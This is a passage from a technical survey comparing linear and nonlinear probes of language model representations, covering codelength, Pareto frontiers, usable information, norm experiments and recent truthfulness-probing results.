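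Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, objected that codelength depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the invented example had 7,200 more sentences, and that the one-hidden-layer probe improved to 0.25 bits per label on them while the linear probe stayed at 0.3. The one-hidden-layer probe would now have the shorter code, with a total of 2,250 bits against the linear probe's 2,510. Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing a target loss and measuring how hard it is to learn a predictor that reaches it. This measure doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, but somebody has to choose the target.

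Researchers still use codelength despite these problems. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used compression to compare how well models encode features of speech sounds across languages with datasets of different sizes. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted codelength because ordinary probing results depend heavily on the probe's settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends simple probes where possible and suggests codelength for weighing accuracy against complexity.

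*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined the online code with control tasks to probe a model of time series. By its strict standard, a selective probe should not compress the control labels at all. The ELMo probes would fail this test. They compressed the first layer's control labels about tenfold, which was possible because each word kept the same random label.

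Another approach compares the probe's capacity with the amount of data. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) considers a probe that can store P bits and has N training examples. If the model contains no information about the labels, the probe's maximum advantage over guessing on the training data is proportional to √(P/N). A high score on a large enough dataset must therefore come partly from the model. The limit is too loose to support that conclusion in the first idiom study. The probe had about 87 parameters per training sentence, so P would far exceed N even at one bit per parameter.

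### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Codelength combines a probe's quality and complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) kept the two separate. Pimentel had earlier led the argument for using the most accurate probe, but this group rejected accuracy alone as a goal.

They argued that choosing the simplest probe is no better. A very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, so it does best on one-hot vectors, which represent only that identity. The comparison may overstate the advantage of these vectors, because the group trained them along with the probe and kept all other vectors fixed.

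Their alternative is to train many probes of varying complexity on the same vectors and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. They then keep every probe for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. One kind of vector is clearly better than another if its frontier is higher everywhere. If the frontiers cross, which kind is better depends on how much complexity one allows. The area under a frontier, called the hypervolume, summarises it in one number.

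Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank and the nuclear norm of the weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent weighted sums of the vector's entries that the probe uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The researchers added the nuclear norm to the training loss as a penalty and varied the penalty's strength to get probes of different complexity.

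An MLP has several weight matrices, so they measured its ability to memorise instead. They shuffled the labels among the tokens, trained the same probe design on the shuffled data and recorded its accuracy on the training data. In Hewitt and Liang's control task, by contrast, all occurrences of a word share a label and the score comes from test data. The group trained 50 designs for each combination of language, task and vector, with zero to five hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units.

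### Why they called for harder tasks

BERT did surprisingly badly on part-of-speech labelling. When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, fastText and one-hot vectors together beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In the MLP experiments, probes with little capacity to memorise were about as accurate as the more complex ones.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blamed the task. Guessing each word's most common label gave 72% to 87% accuracy, depending on the language, which left little room for the contextual information in BERT's embeddings to help. So they tried full dependency parsing, which resembles Hewitt and Liang's task of finding dependency edges. The table shows the hypervolumes (higher is better), with complexity measured by memorisation.

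| Language | Parts of speech: fastText | Parts of speech: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

BERT had a clear advantage on parsing in Basque, English and Finnish, a small one in Turkish and none in Marathi. Most of these results support the call for harder tasks. Linear probes did worse than MLPs on parsing, so the choice of probe may matter more on such tasks than on part-of-speech labelling.

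The frontier still depends on the measure of complexity. For Finnish parts of speech, fastText had a larger hypervolume than BERT under the nuclear norm (0.90 against 0.86), a smaller one under rank (0.78 against 0.80), and an equal one under memorisation. The nuclear norm also has no upper limit, so the group had to choose a cutoff to get a finite area. They recommended publishing the whole curves along with the hypervolumes, so that readers can see where one kind of vector overtakes another.

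### Information that a particular kind of probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limits of the probe into the definition of information. They start with a family V, the set of predictors that an observer is allowed to use. In probing, V might contain all linear probes, or all probes with one hidden layer of 100 units. The remaining uncertainty about a property T, given the representation R, is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

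H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log₂ q(T | R)], over all q in V.

H_V(T) is the lowest cross-entropy that the family can achieve without the representation. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

This is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and a separate quantity if V is any smaller family. So a linear probe's score can be a good estimate of linearly usable information, even though it gives only a loose bound on mutual information.

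Linear and one-hidden-layer probes therefore measure different things. In the earlier example, a property is present exactly when two dimensions, h₁ and h₂, have the same sign. Suppose half the sentences have this property. The usable information is 0 bits for a linear probe, because no weighted sum of the two dimensions helps predict the property. For a one-hidden-layer probe with four ReLU units, it is 1 bit, the property's full entropy. The 1-bit gap is information that the vector contains but a linear probe can't use.

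A family of probes can extract at least as much usable information as any smaller family it contains. A hidden layer with enough ReLU units can reproduce any linear probe, so the true gap between MLP and linear probes is never negative.

### How computation adds usable information

Suppose we add the product h₁h₂ to the vector as an extra dimension. The product is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ, so a linear probe can now predict the property perfectly. The linearly usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit. The mutual information stays the same, because the product is a function of the original vector.

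Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But an ordinary reader can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting it creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes such processing as making existing information more usable, since it adds no new information.

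Reporting a probe's accuracy with its cost resolves the difficulty that BERT's vectors can't contain more information about a property than the sentence does. Hewitt and colleagues compare BERT to decryption because it makes properties easier to predict. They conclude that mutual information is the wrong target for probing.

It also changes how to interpret the false gain that Liang and colleagues constructed, in which adding O² to O helped a linear probe. The gain reflects a real increase in linearly usable information, even though the mutual information stays the same.

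*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of some data within a computing limit. They estimate it roughly as the area between the training loss curve and its final value. Voita and Titov had estimated the cost of a probe in much the same way, by subtracting the final loss from the online codelength.

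### Reading the gap between two probes

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a similar accuracy gap to decide where to steer a language model, which means changing its output by adding a vector to its internal vectors. The gap is the accuracy of an MLP with 512 hidden units minus a linear accuracy. The paper interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding and predicts that steering will fail there, even though the information is present. However, the linear accuracy comes from applying the model's own output layer to the internal vectors. A trained linear probe might find the information in other directions, so a large gap doesn't prove that the encoding is nonlinear.

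Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, made a cleaner comparison on image classifiers. They measured how well a decoder could reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They first fitted a linear decoder exactly, then added a hidden layer that initially contributed nothing, so that training started from the linear solution. Decoders with wider hidden layers often recovered more. But in 18 of 20 cases, the linear decoder and the widest one gave the same result on whether the trained layer preserved more than a random layer. They treated their scores as measures of usable information, which depends on the decoder.

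The main objection to usable information is that it depends on the probe family. Families with 100 and 1,000 hidden units define different quantities, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them. Hewitt and colleagues regard the family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory. They add that codelength still requires choosing which kinds of probe to consider.

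The definition also assumes that one can find the best probe in the family, which requires enough data. Pimentel and Cotterell proved that, under certain conditions, their data-dependent measure approaches usable information as the number of examples grows. Xu and colleagues bounded the error of estimates made from limited data. This bound is larger for more complex families and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

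On a small dataset, the estimated gap between a one-hidden-layer probe and a linear one can therefore be negative, for the same reason as the impossible negative gains for BERT. Such an estimate is not evidence about the format of the information.

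## Does distributed information need a nonlinear probe?

The fact that BERT's embeddings distribute information is not in itself a reason to use an MLP probe. Whether a probe needs to be nonlinear depends on how a property relates to the dimensions that carry it, not on how many there are. A linear probe already takes a weighted sum of all 768 dimensions, so it can combine information spread across them. It fails when no weighted sum can recover the property, which can happen even when only one dimension carries it.

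### Spread and nonlinearity are independent

The table gives an invented property for each combination.

| | One dimension | Many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly readable | Present when h₁ is positive | Present when the average of all 768 dimensions is positive |
| Not linearly readable | Present when h₁ is far from zero in either direction | Present when the vector is long, if every vector is as common as its opposite |

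Two cases from earlier fit the same scheme. Part-of-speech information in Shi and colleagues' translation encoders was distributed, but a linear probe could read it. Liang and colleagues' number O isn't distributed, since it is a single dimension, yet a linear probe can't use it and a hidden layer would help.

A little algebra shows that spreading information out gives an MLP no advantage. Suppose that one dimension carries a property, and rotate all the vectors with an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. The new vectors are h′ = Qh. A typical rotation mixes every old dimension into every new one, so all 768 now carry the property. A linear probe that used the weights A before the rotation can use AQᵀ afterwards and get exactly the same scores:

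(AQᵀ)h′ = AQᵀQh = Ah.

An MLP can absorb the rotation in the same way, by replacing W₁ with W₁Qᵀ. The rotation therefore changes neither probe's best possible score, so the gap between them stays the same. Only a probe limited to a few dimensions does worse after the rotation.

### One vector, two kinds of question

Suppose that a model records two yes-or-no facts about each sentence, s₁ and s₂. Each is +1 or −1, and the four combinations are equally common. The sentence vector is

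x = s₁a + s₂b,

where a and b are fixed vectors at right angles to each other, with no zeros among their 768 entries. Both facts then affect every dimension.

A linear probe with the weights a/|a|² reads s₁ exactly. Since a·b = 0,

a·x/|a|² = s₁(a·a)/|a|² + s₂(a·b)/|a|² = s₁.

Now let the property be whether the two facts agree, that is, whether s₁s₂ = 1. Any weighted sum of x has the form αs₁ + βs₂. Reversing both signs reverses this sum but leaves the property unchanged, as with h₁ and h₂ earlier, so a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy could be misleading here, because a well-placed cut-off classifies three of the four combinations correctly. Training on cross-entropy would not find that cut-off, because the expected loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

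Two ReLU units solve the problem. With u = a/|a|² + b/|b|², the weighted sum u·x equals s₁ + s₂, and

g(u·x) + g(−u·x) = |s₁ + s₂|.

This is 2 when the facts agree and 0 when they disagree. The earlier example with h₁ and h₂ needed four units because those dimensions could take any value.

The same vector thus contains two equally spread-out properties, one that a linear probe can decode perfectly and one that it can't decode at all.

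Without noise, the example isn't strictly distributed, because a single dimension could usually reveal both facts. It becomes distributed if every entry of a and b is 0.1 or −0.1 and each dimension has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of one dimension then predicts s₁ with about 54% accuracy, while a linear probe that combines all 768 dimensions reaches 99.7% because the noise averages out. A linear probe still has an AUC of 0.5 on whether the facts agree, but the four-unit formula from the earlier example is right about 99.4% of the time.

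### What the norm experiments found

In *Probing with Noise*, which Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher cited for their example of the norm, Klubička and Kelleher tested whether a vector's norm carries linguistic information separately from its direction. They had some reason to expect this, because in many static embeddings the norm of a word's vector tracks the word's frequency, and BERT's attention mechanism uses norms to limit the influence of frequent, uninformative words.

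They applied two kinds of noise to sentence vectors. The first replaced a vector's 768 values with random ones and rescaled the result to the original norm, so that only the norm was preserved. The second removed the norm by keeping the vector's direction but giving it a random length from within the range of norms in their data. As a check, they also applied both together, which should leave none of the original vector's information.

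They did this for all ten of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, using averaged vectors from BERT-base's final layer and averaged GloVe vectors. The probe was scikit-learn's MLP with its default 100 hidden units. They trained and tested it 50 times in each condition and treated two average scores as different only if their 99% confidence intervals did not overlap. The table shows the average AUCs.

| Task | BERT: intact | BERT: norm removed | BERT: only the norm | GloVe: only the norm |
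|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.505 | 0.548 |
| Word content | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.501 | 0.504 |
| Tree depth | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.500 | 0.514 |
| Top-level phrases | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 | 0.533 |
| Swapped words | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Tense | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 | 0.501 |
| Subject number | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Object number | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
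| Replaced word (SOMO) | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 | 0.501 |
| Swapped clauses | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.505 | 0.500 |

Klubička and Kelleher concluded that BERT's norm carries information about swapped words, replaced words and top-level phrases. By their own criterion, it also carries information about sentence length, but only barely. In GloVe, the norm instead carries information about length, word content and syntax. They also found that sentences with swapped or replaced words tend to have smaller norms in BERT. Both changes disrupt a word's immediate context, and they suspected that BERT encodes this disruption in the norm.

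This is good evidence that the norm contains some information, but weak evidence that a probe needs it. BERT's norm was most informative on the swapped-words task, but removing it there lowered the AUC by only 0.001, so the direction of the vector evidently contains the same information about swapped words.

BERT's norm seems to carry no information about idioms. Klubička and colleagues had expected some signal, because they thought an idiom disturbs the usual pattern of words in a sentence much as a replaced word does. Their probe's AUC was 0.499 when only the norm was left, compared with 0.841 for both the intact vectors and those without norm information. They left the question open because they considered their evidence from BERT and GloVe conflicting. Yet a year later, two of the researchers, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher, used the norm as their example when justifying an MLP for the same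 idiom collection.

Neither study tried a linear probe. Klubička and Kelleher acknowledged this limitation and said they did not know whether their findings would hold for other probes. Their results therefore can't show that reading the norm requires a hidden layer.

### When a linear probe can read the norm

No weighted sum of a vector's dimensions equals its norm, but a weighted sum can come close when the vectors share a large common component. Write h = μ + e, where μ is the average of all the vectors and e is how far h deviates from it. If e is small compared with μ, then

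|h| ≈ μ·h/|μ| + |e⊥|²/(2|μ|),

where e⊥ is the part of e at right angles to μ. The first term is the length of h's projection onto the mean vector, which a linear probe can compute. The second term is small when the mean is large relative to the spread, and it does no harm if it is about the same for every vector.

This approximation fails if every vector is as common as its opposite. Reversing a vector flips the sign of every weighted sum of its components but leaves its norm unchanged, so a linear probe is at chance on any property that depends only on the norm.

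Klubička and Kelleher point out that the values in BERT's vectors are not centred on zero. The random values they substituted were not centred on zero either. They drew each one uniformly between −5.427 and 1.966, the lowest and highest values in their BERT vectors. Such numbers have a mean of −1.731 and a root mean square of 2.748, so a vector of 768 of them has a norm of about 2.748 × √768 = 76.1. Rescaling it to the original norm n multiplies every value by about n/76.1, which makes the average coordinate about

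−1.731 × n/76.1 = −0.0227n.

A linear probe could therefore estimate the norm by averaging the coordinates and multiplying by −44. The study doesn't report this, but it follows from the range of the random values. The typical error is about 2.9%, or 0.3 at a norm of 10, which is small compared with the range of norms in the data, 7.2 to 13.3. The average of the random values alone would vary by 4.4%, but the length of the random vector varies with it, so rescaling cancels part of the error.

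For GloVe, the random values came from a range much closer to symmetric around zero, −2.545 to 3.198, and each vector had only 300 of them. The same calculation gives an error of about 28%. A linear probe could estimate the norm much more precisely from the noised BERT vectors than from the noised GloVe vectors, although the norm is spread across the dimensions equally in both.

The MLP seems to have decoded BERT's norm poorly. The correlation between the norm and the label was −0.32 for swapped words and −0.23 for replaced words. If the norms in each class are normally distributed with equal variance, the norm alone should give AUCs of about 0.69 and 0.63, but the MLP got 0.556 and 0.527. Overfitting is a likely reason, because a probe of this size can fit patterns in the random values. A linear probe, with about 1% as many parameters, might well have done better.

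Even when vectors are centred on zero, a probe with 100 hidden units can estimate the norm only roughly. If the vectors point in random directions, the share of a vector's length that the probe's 100 weighted sums capture varies by about 7% from one vector to the next, so the probe can't estimate the norm much more precisely than that. It is simpler to calculate the norm and give it to a linear probe as a 769th input, which adds one weight per label and directly tests whether the norm helps.

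### How many dimensions a property occupies

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) measured how widely information about grammar is spread across BERT's dimensions. It distinguished ordinary probing from intrinsic probing, which looks for the dimensions that carry a property. The obvious method is to find the best single dimension, then the dimension that adds most to it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions this way would mean training more than 37,000 probes for each property.

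They avoided this by modelling the vectors for each label, such as past tense, as a multivariate Gaussian with its own mean and covariance matrix. To get the distribution for a subset of dimensions, you delete the entries for the other dimensions from the mean and covariance matrix. A single round of training therefore provides a probe for every subset.

They applied the method to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT and fastText vectors, for properties such as tense, case, number and gender. About 35 BERT dimensions were enough to capture most of the information their method could find about a property, compared with about 10 for fastText. In English, two BERT dimensions largely separated present from past tense. BERT spreads this information more widely than fastText, but 35 dimensions is still less than 5% of its vector.

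These results don't show that the information is linearly readable, because a Gaussian probe isn't linear. When it compares two labels with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, its score includes the term

−½ hᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₂⁻¹)h,

which contains squares and products of dimensions. The term vanishes only if the two matrices are the same. A Gaussian probe could therefore tell whether s₁ and s₂ agree, and could use the norm. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also warned that real vectors are unlikely to follow Gaussian distributions, and their estimates sometimes fell as they added dimensions, which true mutual information can't do.

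Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, developed a method that works with both linear and MLP probes. During training, they repeatedly kept a random subset of dimensions and set the rest to zero, so that a single set of weights would work reasonably well for any subset. They then tested each probe on 100 random subsets of each size. The table shows the estimated mutual information as a share of the property's entropy, averaged over selected properties and languages.

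| Number of dimensions | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The hidden layer helped at every subset size, though Stańczak and colleagues called the advantage of nonlinear probes modest. The linear probe's score rose from about two thirds of the one-hidden-layer probe's score with 10 dimensions to more than 90% with 500. If combining information from many dimensions required a hidden layer, the gap should have widened as the number of dimensions grew. Some of the information is evidently nonlinear, but a weighted sum could recover most of what the larger subsets added.

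*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) supports the same conclusion with a comparison of BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. The researchers joined the vectors from all of a model's layers, which for BERT-base gave 9,984 dimensions, or "neurons", per word. They then trained a linear probe with two penalties. The penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours using few neurons, and the penalty on their squares favours spreading the weight across many.

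They described BERT as the most distributed of the four models. Its most useful neurons came from every layer, while those of the other models were more concentrated in particular layers. The linear probe still tagged parts of speech with 96.0% accuracy on BERT, compared with 96.1% to 96.5% on the other three. On chunking, which divides a sentence into short phrases, BERT had the highest score of the four. Wider distribution did not noticeably hinder the linear probe.

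Durrani and colleagues also ranked the neurons by their weights and retrained the probe on the top ones. With 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, it scored 95.9% on parts of speech. On a harder task, labelling how each word combines with its neighbours, the probe needed 1,500 neurons to match the full set's accuracy of about 92%. The smaller sets also made memorisation harder. For parts of speech, selectivity rose from 14.5 points with all the neurons to 31.7 with the selected ones.

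### Few directions, many neurons

Counting neurons can be misleading, because a property may depend on a few directions that each involve hundreds of dimensions. In the example with s₁ and s₂, all the information lies in a plane containing a and b, although every dimension contributes to it. Hernandez and Andreas (2021) measured the number of directions and the number of dimensions separately in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*.

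In one study, researchers put a learned matrix in front of a one-hidden-layer probe to reduce each vector to d weighted sums, and looked for the smallest d at which the probe came within five percentage points of its best accuracy. Across five BERT layers, identifying parts of speech took 4 to 10 sums, and identifying the type of grammatical relation between two words took 5 or 6. Finding the word that another word depends on took 13 to 20. Hewitt and Liang's control task for parts of speech took 128 or 256 sums in every layer above the input embeddings, so the small numbers for real grammar are not simply a result of how BERT's vectors are arranged in general.

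To count how many of BERT's dimensions these sums use, Hernandez and Andreas took a probe that reads ten such sums and removed the dimensions one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt the probe's performance least. The probe needed more than half of the 768 dimensions to stay within five points of the best accuracy. Part-of-speech information in BERT can therefore lie in ten or fewer directions and still be spread across hundreds of dimensions.

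This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a few dozen dimensions are enough, because the experiments measured different things. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues looked for a small set of dimensions that a probe could work from, and Durrani and colleagues retrained their probe on the neurons they kept. Hernandez and Andreas did not retrain theirs, so it could not learn to rely more on the remaining dimensions. They noted that their figures were upper limits on the number of dimensions needed. Together, the studies suggest that BERT stores grammatical information redundantly, with many dimensions carrying some information about a property that a probe could predict from a few dozen.

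The learned matrix is linear, but the probe used with it was not, so Hernandez and Andreas also tried a linear probe. With the same number of weighted sums, the linear probe predicted parts of speech from BERT embeddings with accuracy within one point of the MLP's in every layer. For dependency edges, its accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower. A dependency edge involves two words, so the answer may depend on how their vectors combine, as agreement depends on s₁ and s₂ together. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe can capture such combinations. Hernandez and Andreas judged the gaps "not large" and concluded that most of the relevant information is linear.

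They also tested whether BERT uses these directions. They found a three-dimensional subspace that distinguishes verb forms and removed it from the final-layer vector of a masked word. BERT became worse at choosing a verb that agreed with its subject, but its choice between singular and plural nouns hardly changed. Removing a four-dimensional subspace for nouns made that choice worse but hardly affected verb agreement. A few directions spread over many neurons can therefore affect the model's predictions, and removing them did not require a nonlinear probe.

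### Linear and curved features in newer models

Researchers now discuss the same question as the "linear representation hypothesis", the idea that neural networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists features that researchers have found to be represented linearly in language models, including sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude and longitude of places.

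They also list exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Other language models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them, and some recurrent networks represent a token's position in concentric layers. These cases contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that all features are linear, but they don't show that nonlinearity is related to how information is distributed across neurons. A circle occupies only two directions, and those directions can involve any number of neurons.

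A circular representation doesn't always call for a nonlinear probe either. Suppose a day appears at angle θ, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. A linear probe can give the day at angle θₖ the score

cos θₖ cos θ + sin θₖ sin θ = cos(θ − θₖ).

A linear probe scores each day with a weighted sum of the two coordinates. The correct day scores highest, so the probe can name all seven days. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, because the two groups alternate around the circle and no straight line divides them.

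An experiment on the board game Othello, described by Lee and colleagues, is a real counterpart to the case of s₁ and s₂. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when pieces were labeled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, but only 62% to 75% when they were labeled black or white. The lower accuracy alone might suggest a nonlinear representation.

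The two ways of labelling a piece, by colour and by whose it is, are related by a product. Let s₁ be +1 if the piece belongs to the player to move, and let s₂ be +1 if that player is Black. The piece is black exactly when s₁s₂ = 1. If the model's vectors also carry s₂ in linear form, a probe with a small hidden layer could compute the colour from s₁ and s₂. Its high score would correctly show that the colour can be recovered, but it could hide the simpler fact that the model represents whose piece it is. The linear probe's failure was useful because it gave the researchers a reason to try another way of labelling the pieces.

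Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linear representation make sense only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Even similar features can differ in whether they are represented linearly. In a 2025 study they cite, Merullo and colleagues found linear representations of relations whose members often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not of rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

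### The claim restated

Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher need a narrower premise than the one they stated. A hidden layer has an advantage if some of the information about a property depends on nonlinear combinations of dimensions, such as products or distances, and is not also available from a weighted sum of the vector's dimensions. This is true whether the combination involves two dimensions or 768.

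In this form, the claim has some support for dependency edges and, to a smaller extent, for the grammatical properties that Stańczak and colleagues tested. The norm supports it only weakly, because BERT's norm adds almost no information beyond the vector's direction, and a linear probe can sometimes recover it anyway. For idiomatic use, the premise could still be true, because the contrast between literal and idiomatic sentences might depend on how a phrase and its context combine. That would be a reason to compare the two probes on the same idiom vectors, but we can't tell which would perform better just from knowing that BERT distributes information.

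## How much the hidden layer gains in practice

Researchers have to train both kinds of probe on the same vectors to find out whether a hidden layer helps with a particular property. In the comparisons described so far, the gains were mostly modest, such as the average of 2.7 points for one of Conneau and colleagues' encoders. Gains on newer models have mostly been this size or smaller, and there have sometimes been losses. A few gains are much larger, but the largest, 68 points, is weak evidence about what the model had learned.

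### Grammar in multilingual models

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) reports the broadest comparison, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. In each task, the probe predicts one grammatical feature of one word in a sentence, such as the tense of an English verb. Each task has 2,000 training sentences. Most tasks have two labels, and Hungarian noun case has the most, with 18. The word vectors come from multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a later multilingual model. For each word, the probe's input is a weighted sum of the vectors from all of a model's layers, and the weights are learned along with the probe.

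Their standard probe had 50 ReLU units. They tried removing the ReLU, removing the whole hidden layer, doubling its width and adding a second hidden layer. Averaged over all tasks, every variant scored within 0.25 percentage points of the standard probe. The standard probe's average accuracy was 90.4% on multilingual BERT and 91.8% on XLM-RoBERTa.

Two of these variants are linear: the probe with no hidden layer and the probe with a hidden layer but no ReLU function. The second computes 50 weighted sums before it scores the labels, but no task has more than 18 labels, so it can represent the same functions as the first. Any difference between their scores must come from training, so a difference of a fraction of a point between a linear probe and an MLP may also come from training rather than the nonlinearity.

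Other choices affected accuracy far more than adding a hidden layer. Probing only the input embeddings instead of the weighted sum lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and giving multilingual BERT's layers random weights lowered it from 90.4% to 73.5%. The average over 247 tasks is strong evidence that a hidden layer has no general advantage for this kind of grammar, though it could hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

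*Model Internal Sleuthing* extended the comparison to six languages and 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B, using an MLP with 64 hidden units. On average, the linear probes were more selective than the MLPs for both inflection and lexemes, at every depth. The results for inflection varied a good deal, and for some models the two probes were equally selective.

On lexemes, the MLP was slightly more accurate at most depths despite being less selective. The paper interprets some of the MLP's extra accuracy as memorisation, which is plausible but unproven, because a probe can be better at both fitting random labels and finding real structure. The two probes also differed in more than the hidden layer. The researchers calculated the linear probe's weights directly with ridge regression, which minimises squared error and penalises large weights, whereas the MLP produced probabilities with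 a softmax.

The paper also concludes that lexemes become "increasingly non-linear" in deeper layers, but the evidence is weak. The linear probe's accuracy falls with depth, in Turkish from 0.95 to 0.25, and the MLP's accuracy falls in much the same way. If the information had only changed from a linear to a nonlinear form, we would expect the MLP's accuracy to stay high. It may fall partly because the MLP's hidden layer has only 64 units, which leaves little room to separate so many lexemes.

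### True and false medical statements

Many recent studies use probes to detect whether a statement is true or a model's answer is reliable. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one. They had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's clinical notes and casual internet writing. They then asked four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters whether each answer was correct, and probed the vector at the last token of the question.

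Mishra and colleagues trained the probes on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles. A linear probe had an average AUC of 0.775 on textbook prose and about 0.68 on the other styles. At the same layers, an MLP with 128 hidden units raised the AUC by an average of 0.037. The confidence intervals of the two probes overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and the researchers concluded that the MLP extracts "no meaningful additional signal".

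Overlapping intervals don't show that the two probes are equally good, as the researchers note in describing their method. With only 100 test questions, the linear probe's intervals on textbook prose were about 0.12 wide, so a gain of 0.037 would be hard to detect in any single case. That gain still isn't negligible, because it is roughly a fifth of the linear probe's own advantage over guessing. The comparison also favoured the linear probe, since the researchers tested the MLP only at the layer where the linear probe had done best.

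The gain is small, however, compared with the linear probe's losses on unfamiliar data. Its AUC fell by 0.12 on questions from a second collection and by 0.21 on questions from a third, where it was between 0.52 and 0.60. A hidden layer would have to reduce these losses to make much practical difference, but the MLP comparison covered only changes of style.

An even simpler probe did better on clinical notes, the style that transferred worst. It averages the vectors of the correct statements and those of the incorrect ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scores a new statement by how far its vector points in the resulting direction. On clinical notes it beat the ordinary linear probe by 0.070 on average, almost twice what the hidden layer gained overall. This suggests that the ordinary linear probe had already fitted the textbook style too closely.

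A linear probe can also be much more accurate than prompting the model. *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained linear probes on up to 1,000 labelled examples to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. With a model of about a billion parameters, the probe answered 79% of questions correctly, while the same model answered 68% correctly when prompted. Some of this gain comes from the labelled examples, which the prompted model did not have, but 11 points is still far more than a hidden layer has added in most of these comparisons.

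### When the hidden layer makes a probe worse

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found the largest loss. Singh asked three language models questions about short texts in English, Hindi and Hinglish, and made the Hinglish texts by replacing some Hindi words with English ones. Singh counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Probes predicted whether an answer was faithful from the model's vector at either the end of the prompt or the end of the answer.

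The table shows the AUC of a linear probe and of an MLP with 64 hidden units. The rows are ordered from the highest share of faithful answers to the lowest.

| Model and language | Faithful answers | Prompt: linear | Prompt: MLP | Answer: linear | Answer: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, English | 86.4% | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.811 | 0.818 |
| Qwen2.5, English | 81.5% | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
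| Mistral, English | 60.9% | 0.755 | 0.785 | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Llama 3.1, Hinglish | 24.4% | 0.932 | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 24.2% | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Qwen2.5, Hinglish | 5.9% | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5, Hindi | 3.3% | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Mistral, Hindi | under 1% | 0.947 | 0.890 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
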